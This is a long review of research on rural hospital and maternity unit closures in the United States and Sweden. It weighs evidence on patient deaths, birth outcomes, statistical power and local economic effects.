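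The death rate among admitted patients can also rise without any additional deaths. A small rural hospital may admit patients whom a busier one would send home. Suppose 89 of every 1,000 admitted patients die, and after the closure the 80 mildest cases are no longer admitted. The same 89 deaths then occur among 920 admissions, so the rate rises from 8.9 to 9.7 percent, an increase as large as the revised effect.

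Gujral and Basu adjusted for patients' other illnesses, which should remove some of the bias from changes in which patients were admitted, but one result suggests that some remained. Before the closures, patients from the affected rural areas were 0.87 percentage points less likely to die in hospital than otherwise similar patients elsewhere, as one would expect if their local hospitals admitted many mild cases. After the closures, the gap almost vanished.

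Doctors have more choice about whether to admit patients with asthma or COPD than patients with a stroke, so a loss of mild cases should show up clearly in the death rate for these two conditions, raising it from the usual 1.6 percent by about 0.1 points. In the first version, the rate instead changed by −0.15 points after rural closures, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.03. At least some of the rise in deaths from the other conditions is therefore probably real.

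### Sepsis, heart attacks and crowding

Long drives do not explain the California results very well. In the first version, rural closures raised deaths from sepsis by 1.54 points, or 9 percent. For heart attacks, where short delays matter, the estimate was 0.09 points, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.60. That interval allows an increase of up to 8 percent, so it does not rule out harm to heart attack patients, but sepsis accounts for most of the measured harm.

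Most of the affected patients did not live in rural places. In the first version of Gujral and Basu's paper, only 18 percent of the 1995 admissions from areas that later lost a rural hospital came from rural ZIP codes. Among urban residents alone, the effect of rural closures was 0.44 points, almost the same as for everyone.

The paper suggests that crowding is part of the reason, since patients from a closed hospital fill beds at neighboring ones. Hospital stays grew after rural closures, by 5.5 hours in the paper's first version and about 7 in the revision, which is consistent with crowding.

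A local economic slump is another possible explanation. In 1995, county unemployment averaged 13.5 percent for patients in the areas that later had rural closures and 7.8 percent for the comparison group. Gujral and Basu adjusted for unemployment and found no sign that death rates in the two groups were diverging before the closures. But with only 16 rural closures in one state, economic trouble in two or three places could influence the result, and standard errors tend to be too small when so few areas are affected.

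### Losing the nearest hospital

Caitlin Carroll's *Impeding Access or Promoting Efficiency?* (2019) accounts better for local decline. It uses Medicare claims to compare, after rural closures, people who lost their nearest hospital with people who lost their second nearest. Both groups live in the same region and probably face the same loss of jobs and young people, so the comparison removes much of the effect of those losses.

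Medicare spending fell among people who lost their nearest hospital, entirely because they were admitted to hospitals less often. Deaths rose among those with time-sensitive conditions. Gujral and Basu report that Carroll estimated the increase at 5 percent. Jeremy Olson of the Minnesota *Star Tribune* reported that the death rate rose by 10 percent among patients who had to travel at least 15 extra miles.

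Carroll's study is the clearest case in the closure literature of a cost measure improving while the intended outcome got worse. An allocation tool that scored closures by Medicare spending per person would count these closures as successes. If some of the patients who were no longer admitted needed a bed, the tool would be counting missed care as savings. Some of the savings may still have been worthwhile, because the increase in deaths was among patients with urgent conditions and other admissions may have been unnecessary. Carroll saw support for both sides of the debate over closures.

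Carroll also tested whether closures help patients by sending them to better hospitals. She told Olson that the next nearest hospital was usually another small one with similar quality scores. If so, most of these patients traveled farther without getting better care. The finding may not apply to closures near cities, where the next hospital can be much larger.

The comparison probably underestimates the harm, because people who lost only their second-nearest hospital now share their nearest one with the closed hospital's patients.

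The death rate among patients admitted for an urgent condition can also rise because hospitals admit fewer mild cases, as in California. Admissions did fall here, but this matters less for heart attacks and strokes than for most illnesses, because doctors seldom send those patients home.

### What it cost to prevent closures

Carroll also approached the question through the critical access hospital program, under which Medicare pays small rural hospitals according to their costs. The program kept some hospitals open that would otherwise have closed. Comparing places by how much the program helped them therefore gives an estimate of the effects of closures, if the program affected patients only by preventing closures.

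The move to cost-based payment reduced closures and deaths, but the spending was large relative to these gains. Olson reports that most of the hospitals would probably have stayed open without the extra money, which is consistent with the low number of averted closures that Pope cites.

The program probably did not reduce deaths only by preventing closures. Hospitals that would have survived anyway also got more money, and may have spent it on staff or equipment that saved lives. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that little was known about how the extra revenue affected quality. The fall in deaths therefore shows that the program as a whole did some good, but it is weaker evidence about closures than the comparison between nearest and second-nearest hospitals.

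The two main studies that found harm from rural closures, one by Carroll and one by Gujral and Basu, appear never to have been published in a journal. Carroll and colleagues listed Carroll's study as a working paper in 2022, and Mullens and colleagues cited both studies as working papers in 2025. Carroll's abstract doesn't give the size of the effect on deaths or a confidence interval.

### Shorter stays at the surviving hospitals

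Closures may also harm patients who never used the closed hospital. Song and Saghafian studied U.S. hospitals near ones that had closed in *The Spillover Effects of Hospital Closures on the Efficiency and Quality*. The remaining hospitals had more patients and responded by shortening stays. Deaths within 30 days rose by 3 percent, according to Gujral and Basu's summary.

A hospital can treat more patients per bed by refilling empty beds faster or by sending patients home sooner. If each patient stays 5 days and the bed then stands empty for 1 day, the bed serves about 61 patients a year. Cutting either the empty time or the stay by half a day raises that to about 66. Patients per bed, a common measure of efficiency, is the same in both cases, but with the shorter stay each patient loses half a day of care.

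Song and Saghafian found that the surviving hospitals mostly took the second route. After the closure, a planner would see better use of beds, one of the main arguments for consolidating hospitals, but would need death or readmission records to notice the harm to patients.

This mechanism cannot explain the deaths in California, where stays got longer after rural closures, and it does not fit the longer stays that Hoffman and colleagues found. Song and Saghafian studied hospital closures in general, and hospitals near a rural closure may respond differently from those near an urban one. A crowded hospital can discharge patients too early or treat them so slowly that they stay longer, and either could raise deaths.

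### Four studies that found no rise in deaths

Four studies reported no clear effect on deaths. In *Access to Care in Rural America* (1995), Rosenbach and Dayhoff followed Medicare beneficiaries around 11 rural hospitals that stopped inpatient care in 1986 or 1987. Joynt and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2015) studied closures nationwide from 2003 to 2011. The other two studies are by Hoffman and colleagues and Mullens and colleagues, whose travel findings appear above.

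A result that is not statistically significant can mean that closures do no harm, or that the study could not have detected any. One way to tell is to check whether the result rules out an increase as large as California's 6 to 9 percent.

| Study | Closures | Deaths counted | Change after closure | Rules out a 6 to 9 percent rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbach and Dayhoff | 11 | All Medicare residents | +9 percent, not significant | No |
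| Joynt and colleagues | Nearly 200 | Medicare patients and residents | No significant change | Unclear |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 32 | Hospital patients aged 65 and over, within 30 days | 0.00 points (0.00 to 0.00) | Unclear |
| Mullens and colleagues | 56 | Medicare surgical patients, within 30 days | −0.32 points (−1.28 to 0.64) | No |

Rosenbach and Dayhoff's summary mentions no adverse effect on mortality, but their figures seem to show harm. In areas that lost a hospital, annual deaths per 1,000 beneficiaries rose from 36.4 in the year before closure to 38.1 two years after. In similar counties that kept their hospitals, the rate fell from 36.5 to 34.9. The difference-in-differences estimate is 3.3 extra deaths per 1,000, or 9 percent. The estimate is only 0.7 when the comparison is with counties that had no hospital at any point, where deaths rose by 1.0 per 1,000.

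The sample was too small for the first of these estimates to be significant. The affected areas had between about 1,100 and 10,500 beneficiaries. An area with 4,000 would have around 146 deaths a year on average, and that number typically varies by about 12, or 3 per 1,000, by chance. With 12 areas of that size in each group, the estimate has a margin of error of about 3.4 deaths per 1,000 either way. Only an effect larger than California's would have stood out clearly.

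Rosenbach and Dayhoff were aware of this and asked for studies with more closures. They had only one year of data from before each closure, so they could not check whether deaths were already rising. The closed hospitals had supplied between 2.5 and 23 percent of their areas' Medicare hospital stays, so most residents were already going elsewhere, and nine of the 11 hospitals had another hospital nearby.

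Joynt and colleagues' study covered many more closures than the others. They found no significant change in hospital admissions or deaths in either rural or urban communities, according to *Rural Hospital Closures Reduce Access to Emergency Care* (2019), a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. They also found some evidence that fewer heart attack patients died, according to Gujral and Basu. This supports the argument that patients can end up at better hospitals.

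The later papers that cite this study report only that its changes were not significant, so they don't show how large an increase it could have missed. Gujral and Basu also question its list of closures, which came partly from American Hospital Association reports. Those listed no closures in California from 2006 to 2011, while Gujral and Basu found 13. If the study missed closures elsewhere too, some areas that had lost a hospital would have been in the comparison group, making any harm look smaller.

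Hoffman and colleagues report 0.00 percentage points for both their estimate and the two ends of its interval. This would make their result the most precise, but their sample is too small for that precision. About 3.4 percent of their 3 million discharges, or roughly 100,000, came from counties that had a closure. With a death rate of 7 percent, chance alone would give a margin of error of about 0.16 points. The figures are probably proportions, so that 0.01 means one percentage point. A value printed as 0.00 could then be up to half a point above or below zero, which would rule out California's revised estimate of 0.78 points but not the original 0.46.

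The baseline mortality rate is also strange. The table comparing closed and open hospitals lists a readmission rate of 18.1 and a mortality rate of 0.3. If both are percentages, only 3 in 1,000 of these older patients died, compared with 70 in 1,000 of Mullens and colleagues' surgical patients. A measure that misses most deaths would also miss most of any increase. Until someone clarifies the units and the baseline, the result is weak evidence for either side.

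The steep rise in hospital stays that Hoffman and colleagues estimated could also hide harm. If the rise is real and many of the extra patients were only mildly ill, the death rate among patients could fall even if the sickest did worse. The researchers saw no change in patients' recorded illnesses, which makes this somewhat less likely.

They also looked at deaths in the whole county, so that the result would not depend on who was admitted, and again found no change. This is a sensible check, but a county total dilutes the effect of a small hospital on deaths, as it does the effect on travel. Suppose 1,000 of the 68,000 residents in an average county with a closure are admitted to hospital each year with one of the four conditions studied in California, and a closure raises their risk of death by 0.78 percentage points. That would add about 8 deaths a year in a county that already has around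 680. Even with 32 such counties and two years of data on either side of the closures, chance would give a margin of error of about 9 deaths per county.

Mullens and colleagues studied surgical patients, including 36,884 who had lost their nearest hospital and 43,185 who had lost their second nearest. About 7 percent of each group died within 30 days. Relative to that rate, their interval runs from an 18 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. Its upper end is just above the larger California estimate in relative terms, so the study can rule out a much larger increase in deaths but not one of that size.

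The average for this group probably hides some variation too. If the median of seven such operations a year is typical, the closed hospitals performed about an eighth of the operations among people who lived nearest to them. The rest would have been done elsewhere anyway. An extra risk of 4 points among patients who had to switch hospitals would therefore raise the group's average by only half a point.

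Other outcomes mostly looked similar. Complications rose by 0.95 points (interval −0.73 to 2.64) and repeat operations by 0.72 (−0.14 to 1.58), but neither change was significant. Readmissions seem to have fallen slightly. Results were much the same for unplanned operations alone. Together, these results make it unlikely that closures greatly harmed surgical patients.

### Why the results differ

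All four studies covered only Medicare patients, who have fairly good insurance. In the revised California results, rural closures raised deaths by 7.3 percent among Medicare patients, 11.3 percent among Medicaid patients, and 12.6 percent among nonwhite patients. These figures suggest that a study of Medicare patients would underestimate the harm to other patients. They do not explain why the four studies found no effect, because 7.3 percent is still a sizable increase.

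The effect of a hospital closure on deaths depends on the type of illness. Mullens and colleagues point out that an inflamed appendix or gallbladder can often wait up to a day for treatment, while a heart attack or stroke may need it within minutes or hours. Gujral and Basu summarize earlier California research showing the same contrast. In Los Angeles County, hospital closures led to more deaths from heart attacks and accidental injuries. When emergency departments closed in the state, deaths at neighboring hospitals rose by about 5 percent overall, and by 8 to 10 percent for sepsis, stroke and heart attack.

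Studies that count deaths from all causes dilute such effects. Suppose the urgent conditions cause 30 percent of deaths in an area, and a closure raises deaths from them by 9 percent. Total deaths then rise by less than 3 percent, which none of the studies above would be likely to detect. The increase would still matter to the families involved, and total deaths are the right quantity for a planner to care about, but the effect of closing a small hospital on that total is hard to measure.

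Some of the disagreement may come from statistical methods. Closures happen in different years, and the usual form of difference-in-differences can use places that closed early as a comparison for places that closed late. Suppose one town loses its hospital in 2000, and the closure causes 4 extra deaths in 2004 and 6 in 2006. Another town loses its hospital in 2005, and that closure causes 1 extra death in 2006. Between 2004 and 2006, extra deaths rise by 2 in the first town and by 1 in the second. Using the first town as the comparison would therefore suggest that the second closure prevented one death, when it actually caused one.

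Hoffman et al. and Mullens et al. used newer methods designed to avoid this error. Gujral and Basu did not, but about two-thirds of their patients lived in areas that never had a closure, which limits the error. If the harm from a closure grows over time, the error would tend to make their estimate too low.

Hospital closures can harm patients in ways that death rates don't measure. Rosenbach and Dayhoff describe a 1990 study by Bindman and colleagues, who surveyed former patients of a public hospital that had closed in a rural California county. More of them had lost their regular doctor and been refused care than patients of a comparison hospital. They also rated their own health lower and reported more pain. The study covered one closed hospital, whose patients were probably poorer than average, so it shows only that such harm is possible.

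Isolation is probably the most important difference for anyone choosing which hospital to close. Carroll's 10 percent increase among people who had to travel at least 15 extra miles was twice the average effect. Hoffman and colleagues found that readmissions rose only where the nearest other hospital was more than 50 miles away. They report an increase of 0.10 percentage points (interval 0.00 to 0.19), but if this too is a proportion, the increase is about 10 points, which is very large. The average distance to the next hospital was 17 miles, so at most five of the 32 hospitals can have been that isolated, and the result may depend on one or two towns.

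Remote hospitals have closed less often than those near cities, so the average effect in each of these studies mainly reflects places with another hospital within reach. A planner who used that average to estimate the harm from closing a remote hospital would probably set it too low.

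## Births after maternity unit closures

Most of the evidence on deaths comes from heart attacks and strokes, but childbirth is different because a pregnant woman has months to plan where to go. Small rural hospitals seldom have staff who deliver babies every day or an intensive care unit for newborns. Closing a small maternity unit adds the risk of a long drive in labor, but it may also make birth safer by sending women to a hospital that has both.

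### How many units have closed

Katy Kozhimannil, who directs the University of Minnesota's rural health research center, and colleagues published the latest count by hospital in JAMA in January 2025. According to a summary by the maternity care group OPQIC, *Obstetric Care Access at Rural and Urban Hospitals in the United States*, 537 US hospitals stopped offering obstetric care between 2010 and 2022, and 138 started. Rural hospitals made up 238 of those that stopped and 26 of those that started. The share of rural hospitals without obstetric care rose from 43.1 percent in 2010 to 52.4 percent in 2022.

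The Minnesota center's *Availability of Hospital-Based Obstetric Services in the United States by County, 2010–2023* (2026) reports that 269 counties lost all their hospital obstetric services over that period. By the end of it, 60 percent of rural counties had none. Of the 269 losses, 26 came between 2022 and 2023, compared with about 20 a year before that. Trilliant Health (2025), a health data company, found at least 25 more maternity closures in the first ten months of 2025.

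In *Health Care Centralization*, Fischer, Royer and White (2024) found 605 counties that lost all obstetric services at some point between 1989 and 2019. About a fifth of them later regained some.

Small units close mainly because they must keep obstetricians, anesthesiologists and nurses on call no matter how few babies are born there. *The Effect of Hospital Maternity Ward Closures on Maternal and Infant Health* (Battaglia, 2025) reports that the units that closed had delivered around 160 babies a year. A unit needs about 200 to cover its costs. Medicaid also pays a flat rate for a delivery, however complicated. Scott Lorch, a neonatologist in Philadelphia, says in *America's Rural Hospitals Are Shutting Down Maternity Wards* that a small hospital may do better by turning a maternity bed into a general one or leaving it unstaffed.

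### Distance against volume

Fischer and colleagues describe four ways a closure can affect mothers and babies. Women may skip prenatal visits that are now farther away, they may reach the delivery room late or not at all, and the remaining units may become crowded. The fourth effect, and the only one that clearly helps, is that women may end up in a better hospital.

For a woman who would have used the local unit, let $r_0$ be the risk of a bad outcome there and $r_1$ the risk at the hospital she goes to instead. Let $\delta$ be the risk added by the longer trip and the missed visits, and $\kappa$ the risk added by crowding. If a share $s$ of the county's mothers used the local unit, the average risk in the county changes by

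$$\Delta = s\,\big[(r_1 - r_0) + \delta + \kappa\big]$$

The closure helps the women who had to switch if the new hospital is better than the old one by more than $\delta + \kappa$. Because $s$ is often small, county averages may change little even when the effect on these women is large. The formula also leaves out women who already used the larger hospital and now share it with more patients.

How often the goals of short travel and high birth volume conflict depends on geography. *Birth Volume and Geographic Distribution of US Hospitals With Obstetric Services* counts about 2.5 million births at low-volume hospitals between 2010 and 2018, 62 percent of them within 30 miles of a busier maternity hospital. The conflict is harder to resolve for the other 38 percent, which took place at hospitals that were isolated or more than 30 miles from a busier one.

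### More births in the wrong place

The best-known evidence of harm is a 2018 JAMA study by Kozhimannil and colleagues. They followed the 1,086 rural counties that had a hospital maternity service in 2004 and compared births in counties that lost it over the next ten years with births in counties that kept it. They looked for a jump right after the loss and a change in the trend afterward.

In remote counties (those not next to an urban area), births outside a hospital rose by 0.70 percentage points after maternity units closed, from a base of about 1 percent. Births in hospitals without a maternity unit, often in the emergency room, rose by 3.06 points from less than half a percent. Preterm births rose by 0.67 points from 12 percent, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *Rural Maternity Care Losses Lead to Childbirth Risks* (2018).

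In rural counties next to an urban area, the clear change was a rise of 1.80 percentage points in the share of births at hospitals without a maternity unit. The increase then shrank by 0.19 points a year, according to the abstract as reprinted by The Daily Yonder (2022). At that pace, it would take more than nine years to disappear.

### Two national studies that found benefits

Fischer's team and Battaglia independently reached similar conclusions. Both used US birth certificates and identified closures by a collapse in a county's hospital births.

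Battaglia matched 209 counties that lost their last maternity unit between 2002 and 2012 with 209 that kept theirs. Each match was in the same state, so that both counties had the same Medicaid rules, but never in a neighboring county, where patients from the closed unit might have gone. Fischer and colleagues covered 488 counties over 31 years and left out counties that received many of the displaced mothers. The table shows results from Battaglia's August 2023 manuscript alongside those of Fischer and colleagues. An asterisk marks changes that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

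| Outcome | Battaglia: before | Battaglia: change | Fischer and colleagues: before | Fischer and colleagues: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births outside the home county | 78.6% | +18.1 points* | 71.7% | +27.5 points* |
| Births outside a hospital | 1.1% | +0.3 points* | 1.3% | +0.1 points |
| Prenatal care | 38.3% had ten visits or fewer | +2.4 points* | 11.1 visits | −0.17 visits* |
| Cesarean births | 31.6% | −1.3 points* | 28.0% | −1.1 points* |
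| Preterm births | 13.1% | −0.7 points* | 11.5% | +0.1 points |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 7 | 0 | 6.6 | +0.02 |

Most women in these counties were already giving birth elsewhere, and after the closure nearly all of them did. Few gave birth outside a hospital. Fischer and colleagues found that inductions between 37 and 39 weeks rose by 1.7 percentage points, with about two-thirds of the increase at 39 weeks, when induction is unlikely to do harm. The rise is consistent with scheduling births to avoid an hour's drive in labor.

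The fall in cesareans is the main benefit. A cesarean is major surgery, and women with little medical need for one are better off without it. Battaglia estimated each woman's need from her age, previous births and complications. The cesarean rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, from 16.3 percent, among women with low need and did not change among those with high need. The rate fell by 2.5 percentage points where births shifted to counties that performed fewer cesareans, and showed no clear change elsewhere.

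Fischer and colleagues, however, found a decline among high-need mothers too, so they did not call the overall drop an improvement, although they saw no worse outcomes in that group. A 2024 paper in *Health Services Research* suggests that the hospital matters as much as the doctor. After a unit closed, physicians who moved to a hospital less than 20 miles away performed cesareans and similar interventions less often than before, according to Axios' *Maternity ward closures' tradeoffs* (2024).

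The 1.1-point drop in the county-wide cesarean rate is believable. If only the 27.5 percent of mothers who switched counties were affected, their rate fell by 4 points. This is close to the average difference between counties, since those that received displaced mothers had cesarean rates 3.4 points lower than those that lost their unit.

The same check casts doubt on another reported benefit, fewer complications for mothers. Fischer and colleagues found that blood transfusions fell by 0.19 percentage points from 0.7 percent, and severe tears by 0.28 points from 1.1 percent. Among the women who switched, those would be falls of about 0.7 and 1.0 points, enough to nearly eliminate both complications. The closed units may have had much higher rates than the county average, or the larger hospitals may record complications less fully on birth certificates. Battaglia judged the certificates' data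 on mothers' complications too limited to use.

### Infant and maternal deaths

Neither study found a clear rise in infant deaths, but they differ in how large a rise they can rule out. Battaglia's estimate has a margin of error of about 2 deaths per 1,000 births either way, compared with a base rate of 7, so the study could have missed a rise of more than a quarter. Fischer and colleagues can rule out a county-wide rise of more than 5.4 percent, but that average includes women who would have left anyway. If the closure affected only the women who switched because of it, infant deaths in that group could have risen by up to about 1.3 per 1,000 births without the study detecting it.

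One of their estimates does show a significant rise in infant deaths, of 0.88 per 1,000, or 13 percent. It comes from a newer statistical method designed for closures that happen in different years. They consider it a fluke because the method compares everything with the year before the closure, when infant deaths happened to be low. Using the year before that as the baseline brings the estimate close to zero. Their estimate for deaths in the first 28 days, which depend most on delivery care, was also slightly negative. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the reassuring result depends on the choice of baseline year.

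Maternal deaths are too rare to study this way. Fischer and colleagues count one maternal death for every 53 infant deaths, and 40 percent of the counties with closures had no maternal deaths in 31 years.

Infant deaths did not rise, probably because 84 percent of mothers in the highest-risk groups were already giving birth outside their county in the year before closure. Some high-risk women still do not reach a suitable hospital, and *Risk appropriate childbirth care among higher risk pregnant rural residents* (2025) lists distance and insurance among the factors.

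### Why the American studies disagree

Remoteness explains some of the difference between Kozhimannil's results and the other two. Battaglia split the closures by distance to the next maternity unit. In the more distant half, the share of women with ten or fewer prenatal visits rose by 3.9 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.1 points in the nearer half. Preterm births did not rise in the more distant half. The margin of error there allows an increase of at most 0.6 points, just under Kozhimannil's estimate of 0.67. But that half is a broader group than the remote counties in Kozhimannil's JAMA study, so both results could be right.

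The estimates differ most for births in hospitals without a maternity unit. Kozhimannil found an increase of about 3 percentage points in remote counties. Battaglia found that the share of births in a hospital *with* a unit fell by only 1.2 points in the distant half in the year of closure, and by 0.7 points on average afterward.

Misdated closures may be part of the problem. Battaglia warns that the American Hospital Association's survey, on which earlier work relied, can get the year of a closure wrong because about a fifth of hospitals do not reply. If a study dates a closure a year too early, it counts the unit's last ordinary deliveries as births in a hospital without a maternity unit. That error would produce only a brief spike, but the increase near cities faded slowly, so some of it is probably real.

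National averages can also hide harm to particular groups. *Obstetric Unit Closures and Racial/Ethnic Disparity in Health* (Chatterji, Ho and Wu, 2023) compared matched rural counties from 2005 to 2018 and found no consistent effect on health overall. After a closure, women in general became more likely to deliver in an urban county, but Black mothers did not, and their infants showed a more consistent pattern of worse health. Fischer and colleagues, by contrast, found that Black mothers were the group most likely to shift their deliveries to a county with a large newborn intensive care unit, but had too little data to compare health across groups precisely. In North Carolina, *Exploration of the Effects of Rural Obstetric Unit Closures on Birth Outcomes* (Sullivan, Denslow and colleagues, 2020) found that closures fell disproportionately on women on Medicaid and that effects varied by area.

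Studies differ on whether a move to a bigger hospital counts as a benefit. In Columbia County, Arkansas, the median trip grew from 2.5 to 32.6 miles after the local unit closed. The share of births at a hospital whose level of care matched the baby's needs fell from 58.6 to 20.5 percent, according to *Inequitable access to risk-appropriate neonatal care*. Almost all of that drop came from babies born at more advanced hospitals than they needed. Fischer and colleagues would count the same move as an improvement. It may benefit the baby, but it also fills specialized units with healthy newborns.

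### Sweden: better for babies, worse for mothers

Sweden closed about a third of its maternity wards in a wave of mergers. *Does Health-Care Consolidation Harm Patients?* (Avdic, Lundborg and Vikström, 2024) used data on all hospital births from 1990 to 2004 to compare areas that the closures affected to different degrees. Injuries to mothers during delivery increased, while signs of distress before birth and injuries to newborns declined.

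Distance had no detectable effect on mothers. Overcrowded wards caused most of the harm to them, while babies benefited mainly from the move to larger, better wards. Lund University's *The Impact of Maternity Ward Closures on Maternal and Neonatal Health* adds that more women had prolonged labor.

The finding of harm to mothers is more robust than the finding of benefit to infants, which appeared only in the later version of the paper. The 2018 working paper, *Mergers and Birth Outcomes*, already reported harm to mothers, but the effects on infants were small and insignificant.

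Crowding probably matters less in rural America, where counties that lost a unit had only 3 percent as many births as the counties that took their patients. Battaglia also found almost no change in care or infant health among women in those receiving counties. An earlier study by Lorch and colleagues estimated that newborn deaths rose 50 percent in Philadelphia, where 9 of 19 units closed between 1995 and 2005. That estimate is imprecise, but a city losing nearly half its units is closer to the Swedish case than to a rural county losing one.

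### What a planner would have predicted

A planner who judged these closures by deliveries per unit or cost per birth would have favored closing the small units, while one who used a drive-time standard would have opposed it.

| Closures | Deliveries per unit and cost per birth | Drive-time standard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural US, average | Close | Keep open | Fewer cesareans and prenatal visits, no clear change in infant deaths |
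| Remote US counties | Close | Keep open | More births in hospitals without a unit; studies disagree on preterm births |
| Sweden | Close | Keep open | More injuries to mothers, fewer to babies |

Judging maternity units by their number of deliveries gave roughly the right answer for the average American closure, but partly by luck. Cesareans fell clearly only where the receiving county already performed fewer of them, so the planner needed to know how often the next hospital performed cesareans as well as its size.

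In Sweden, the same measure would have hidden the harm to mothers, which came from crowding. For example, a ward that spends $10 million a year on 1,000 births spends $10,000 on each. If 300 more women arrive while staffing and spending stay the same, deliveries rise by 30 percent and the cost per birth falls to about $7,700. Both figures improve because the ward is more crowded. A limit on births per midwife would have revealed the crowding, but neither measure includes one.

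Under a drive-time standard, planners would have expected closures to cause harm almost everywhere. In the first year after a closure in the United States, the median county was 37 miles from the nearest county with a maternity unit. Yet Fischer and colleagues found no sign that outcomes worsened with distance within the range they could observe. They draw no conclusions about extreme distances because only one county in twenty was more than 68 miles away. Planners would have been right about prenatal visits and births in unequipped hospitals, but wrong to treat every added mile as dangerous when most women were already driving past the local unit. Planners who follow such standards, as the Dutch do with their 45-minute model for acute maternity care, may keep units open that few mothers use. Georgia would go further than keeping such units open if it built the 56 hospitals needed to eliminate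 its maternity care deserts.

These results come from units that most local mothers had already stopped using. Battaglia warns that harm could still appear as more units close. It would be most likely in places where women have nowhere else to go.

### What claims data cannot record

All of these studies used birth records. A planner with only insurance claims would see less, because a birth at home or in a car generates no bill for a hospital delivery. If an ambulance brings the mother and baby in afterward, the claim may look like one for any other hospital stay.

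Births outside a hospital are also rare in any one county. A typical county that lost its unit has roughly 750 births a year among its residents, estimated from the 160 local deliveries and the share of women who left. Battaglia's estimate implies about two extra births a year outside a hospital in such a county. Nobody could distinguish that increase from chance by watching a single county, even with perfect records.

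Missed prenatal visits are more common and even harder to detect. At 0.17 fewer visits per pregnancy, the same county loses about 130 visits a year. The missed visits and the fall in cesareans both appear as small savings in the claims, so a measure of spending per birth would credit the closure for both, even though fewer cesareans spare women an operation they did not need and missed visits may leave their blood pressure unchecked.

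Birth certificates have gaps too. Battaglia lists several harms they would miss, including trouble finding transport or childcare, poor communication between local doctors and those at the delivery hospital, and the stress of the closure itself.

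## Local jobs, doctors, voting and residents' own accounts

The average rural hospital that closed between 2005 and 2017 had 187 full- and part-time staff, according to *Economic Consequences of Hospital Closures* (Alexander and Richards, 2021). Ending their wages counts as a saving in a health budget, but the town loses the same money as income. Public Health Post's *The Toll of Rural Hospital Closures* reports that 16 of the 21 studies of closures in a systematic review by Mills and colleagues focused on economic and employment outcomes.

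### Income and jobs

*The effect of rural hospital closures on community economic health* (Holmes, Slifkin and colleagues, 2006) gives an often-cited estimate for rural counties that lost a hospital in the 1990s. When a community's only hospital closed, income per person fell by $703, or 4 percent, and the unemployment rate rose by 1.6 percentage points. Where another hospital remained, income fell for two years, with no lasting effect. In a press release on Newswise, Holmes suggested that private employers value having a hospital nearby. Population changed little after either kind of closure, so people moving away probably doesn't explain the fall in income.

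The study compared counties that lost a hospital only with counties that would lose one later. A 2019 Kansas City Fed analysis by the economist Kelly Edmiston compared counties that lost hospitals with counties that kept them. It covered closures from 2011 to 2016 in counties with no town of 10,000 people or more.

| Average yearly growth | Three years before | Three years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
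| Jobs, counties with a closure | 0.0% | −0.5% | −0.5 points |
| Jobs, other counties | +0.3% | +0.7% | +0.4 points |
| Total wages, counties with a closure | +3.0% | +1.1% | −1.9 points |
| Total wages, other counties | +2.7% | +3.0% | +0.3 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate is that a hospital closure lowers job growth by 0.9 percentage points a year, or about 2.7 percent of jobs over three years. The median county that lost a hospital had 5,694 jobs, so it would lose about 150, which is roughly what one small hospital employs. These figures are therefore little evidence that other employers cut jobs too.

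The effect on local employment depends heavily on the size of the county. Calhoun Memorial Hospital in Georgia employed 94 of its county's 1,249 workers when it closed in 2013. Over the next three years the county's employment fell by an average of 4.4 percent a year, and it had not recovered by 2019. Lake Whitney Medical Center in Texas had 67 staff in a county with 9,484 jobs, and the county's employment soon passed its earlier level. About one in six of the small-town counties that still had a hospital had fewer than 2,000 jobs, so the effect of a closure there would probably be closer to Calhoun's.

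### Whether decline or closure comes first

A struggling economy can also close a hospital. Suppose a county's main factory shuts. The workers with the best insurance move away, the hospital runs out of money and closes, and jobs keep disappearing as they would have anyway. Someone who compared the county before and after the closure would blame the closure for losses that the factory caused. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is actually the cause. Economic decline can also close a hospital whose closure then deepens the decline.

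Researchers try to separate the two by checking whether counties that lost a hospital were falling behind other counties before it closed. Alexander and Richards did this for about 120 counties with a closure and more than 1,600 without one. For three years before the closures, health care jobs followed the same path in both groups. They then fell by 10 to 12 percent in the counties that lost a hospital and stayed down for the next three years. The average affected county had 3,868 health care jobs, so a 10 percent fall is about 390 jobs, or twice the staff of the average closed hospital. The other half of the losses probably came from employers that depended on the hospital, such as surgeons' practices, medical suppliers and home health agencies. Neighboring counties showed no overall gain in health care jobs.

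Where a hospital kept some services, the fall in health care jobs was 50 to 60 percent as large as after a complete closure. Conversion may not explain the difference, because the counties with complete closures were poorer to begin with.

Private jobs outside health care didn't measurably change, and neither did average credit scores or unpaid debts. But Alexander and Richards could rule out only a fall in those jobs of more than 2 to 3 percent. Their figures imply that the average affected county had roughly 15,000 private jobs outside health care, so a loss of 300 to 450 of them, about as many as the lost health care jobs, could have gone undetected.

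Their evidence on reverse causation changed between versions. In the first draft, from July 2021, Alexander and Richards reported that mortgage lending was already weakening in the affected counties before the hospitals closed. They thought population loss had damaged the hospitals' finances. Maria Polyakova, a health economist at Stanford, concluded from the draft that a declining economy was more likely to cause closures than to result from them. In the January 2023 revision, they found that housing markets were stable before and after closures. The revision used newer statistical methods. It also covered three years on either side of a closure instead of six, so a slow decline would have been harder to see. The draft's finding is now weak evidence for reverse causation.

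Better evidence comes from a 2022 study by Chatterjee, Lin and Venkataramani of the University of Pennsylvania. They found that health care jobs fell by 14 percent after closures, but none of their nine other economic measures got significantly worse, according to Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute. Income per person and total jobs had already been declining for up to seven years before the hospitals closed.

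Two other studies suggest that closures do wider economic damage. *Rural Hospital Closures and Local Economic Decline* (Vogler, 2020) found falls in employment, income, population and rents that grew over time, with little or no sign of decline before the closures. Most of the effect came from counties that lost their only hospital or where hospitals supplied a large share of the jobs. *The Economic Effects of Rural Hospital Closures* (Malone, Planey and colleagues, 2022) covered 1,759 rural counties, 109 of which had a closure. The labor force and population shrank after closures, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Rural hospital closures affect more than health outcomes*, and the effects could take years to appear. A study that stopped after three years could miss them.

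Every study that measured health care jobs separately found a large loss after closures. The effect on the rest of the economy is probably small in most counties and larger where the only hospital closed. Holmes and colleagues found this pattern, as did Vogler using different methods. Alexander and Richards did not test for it.

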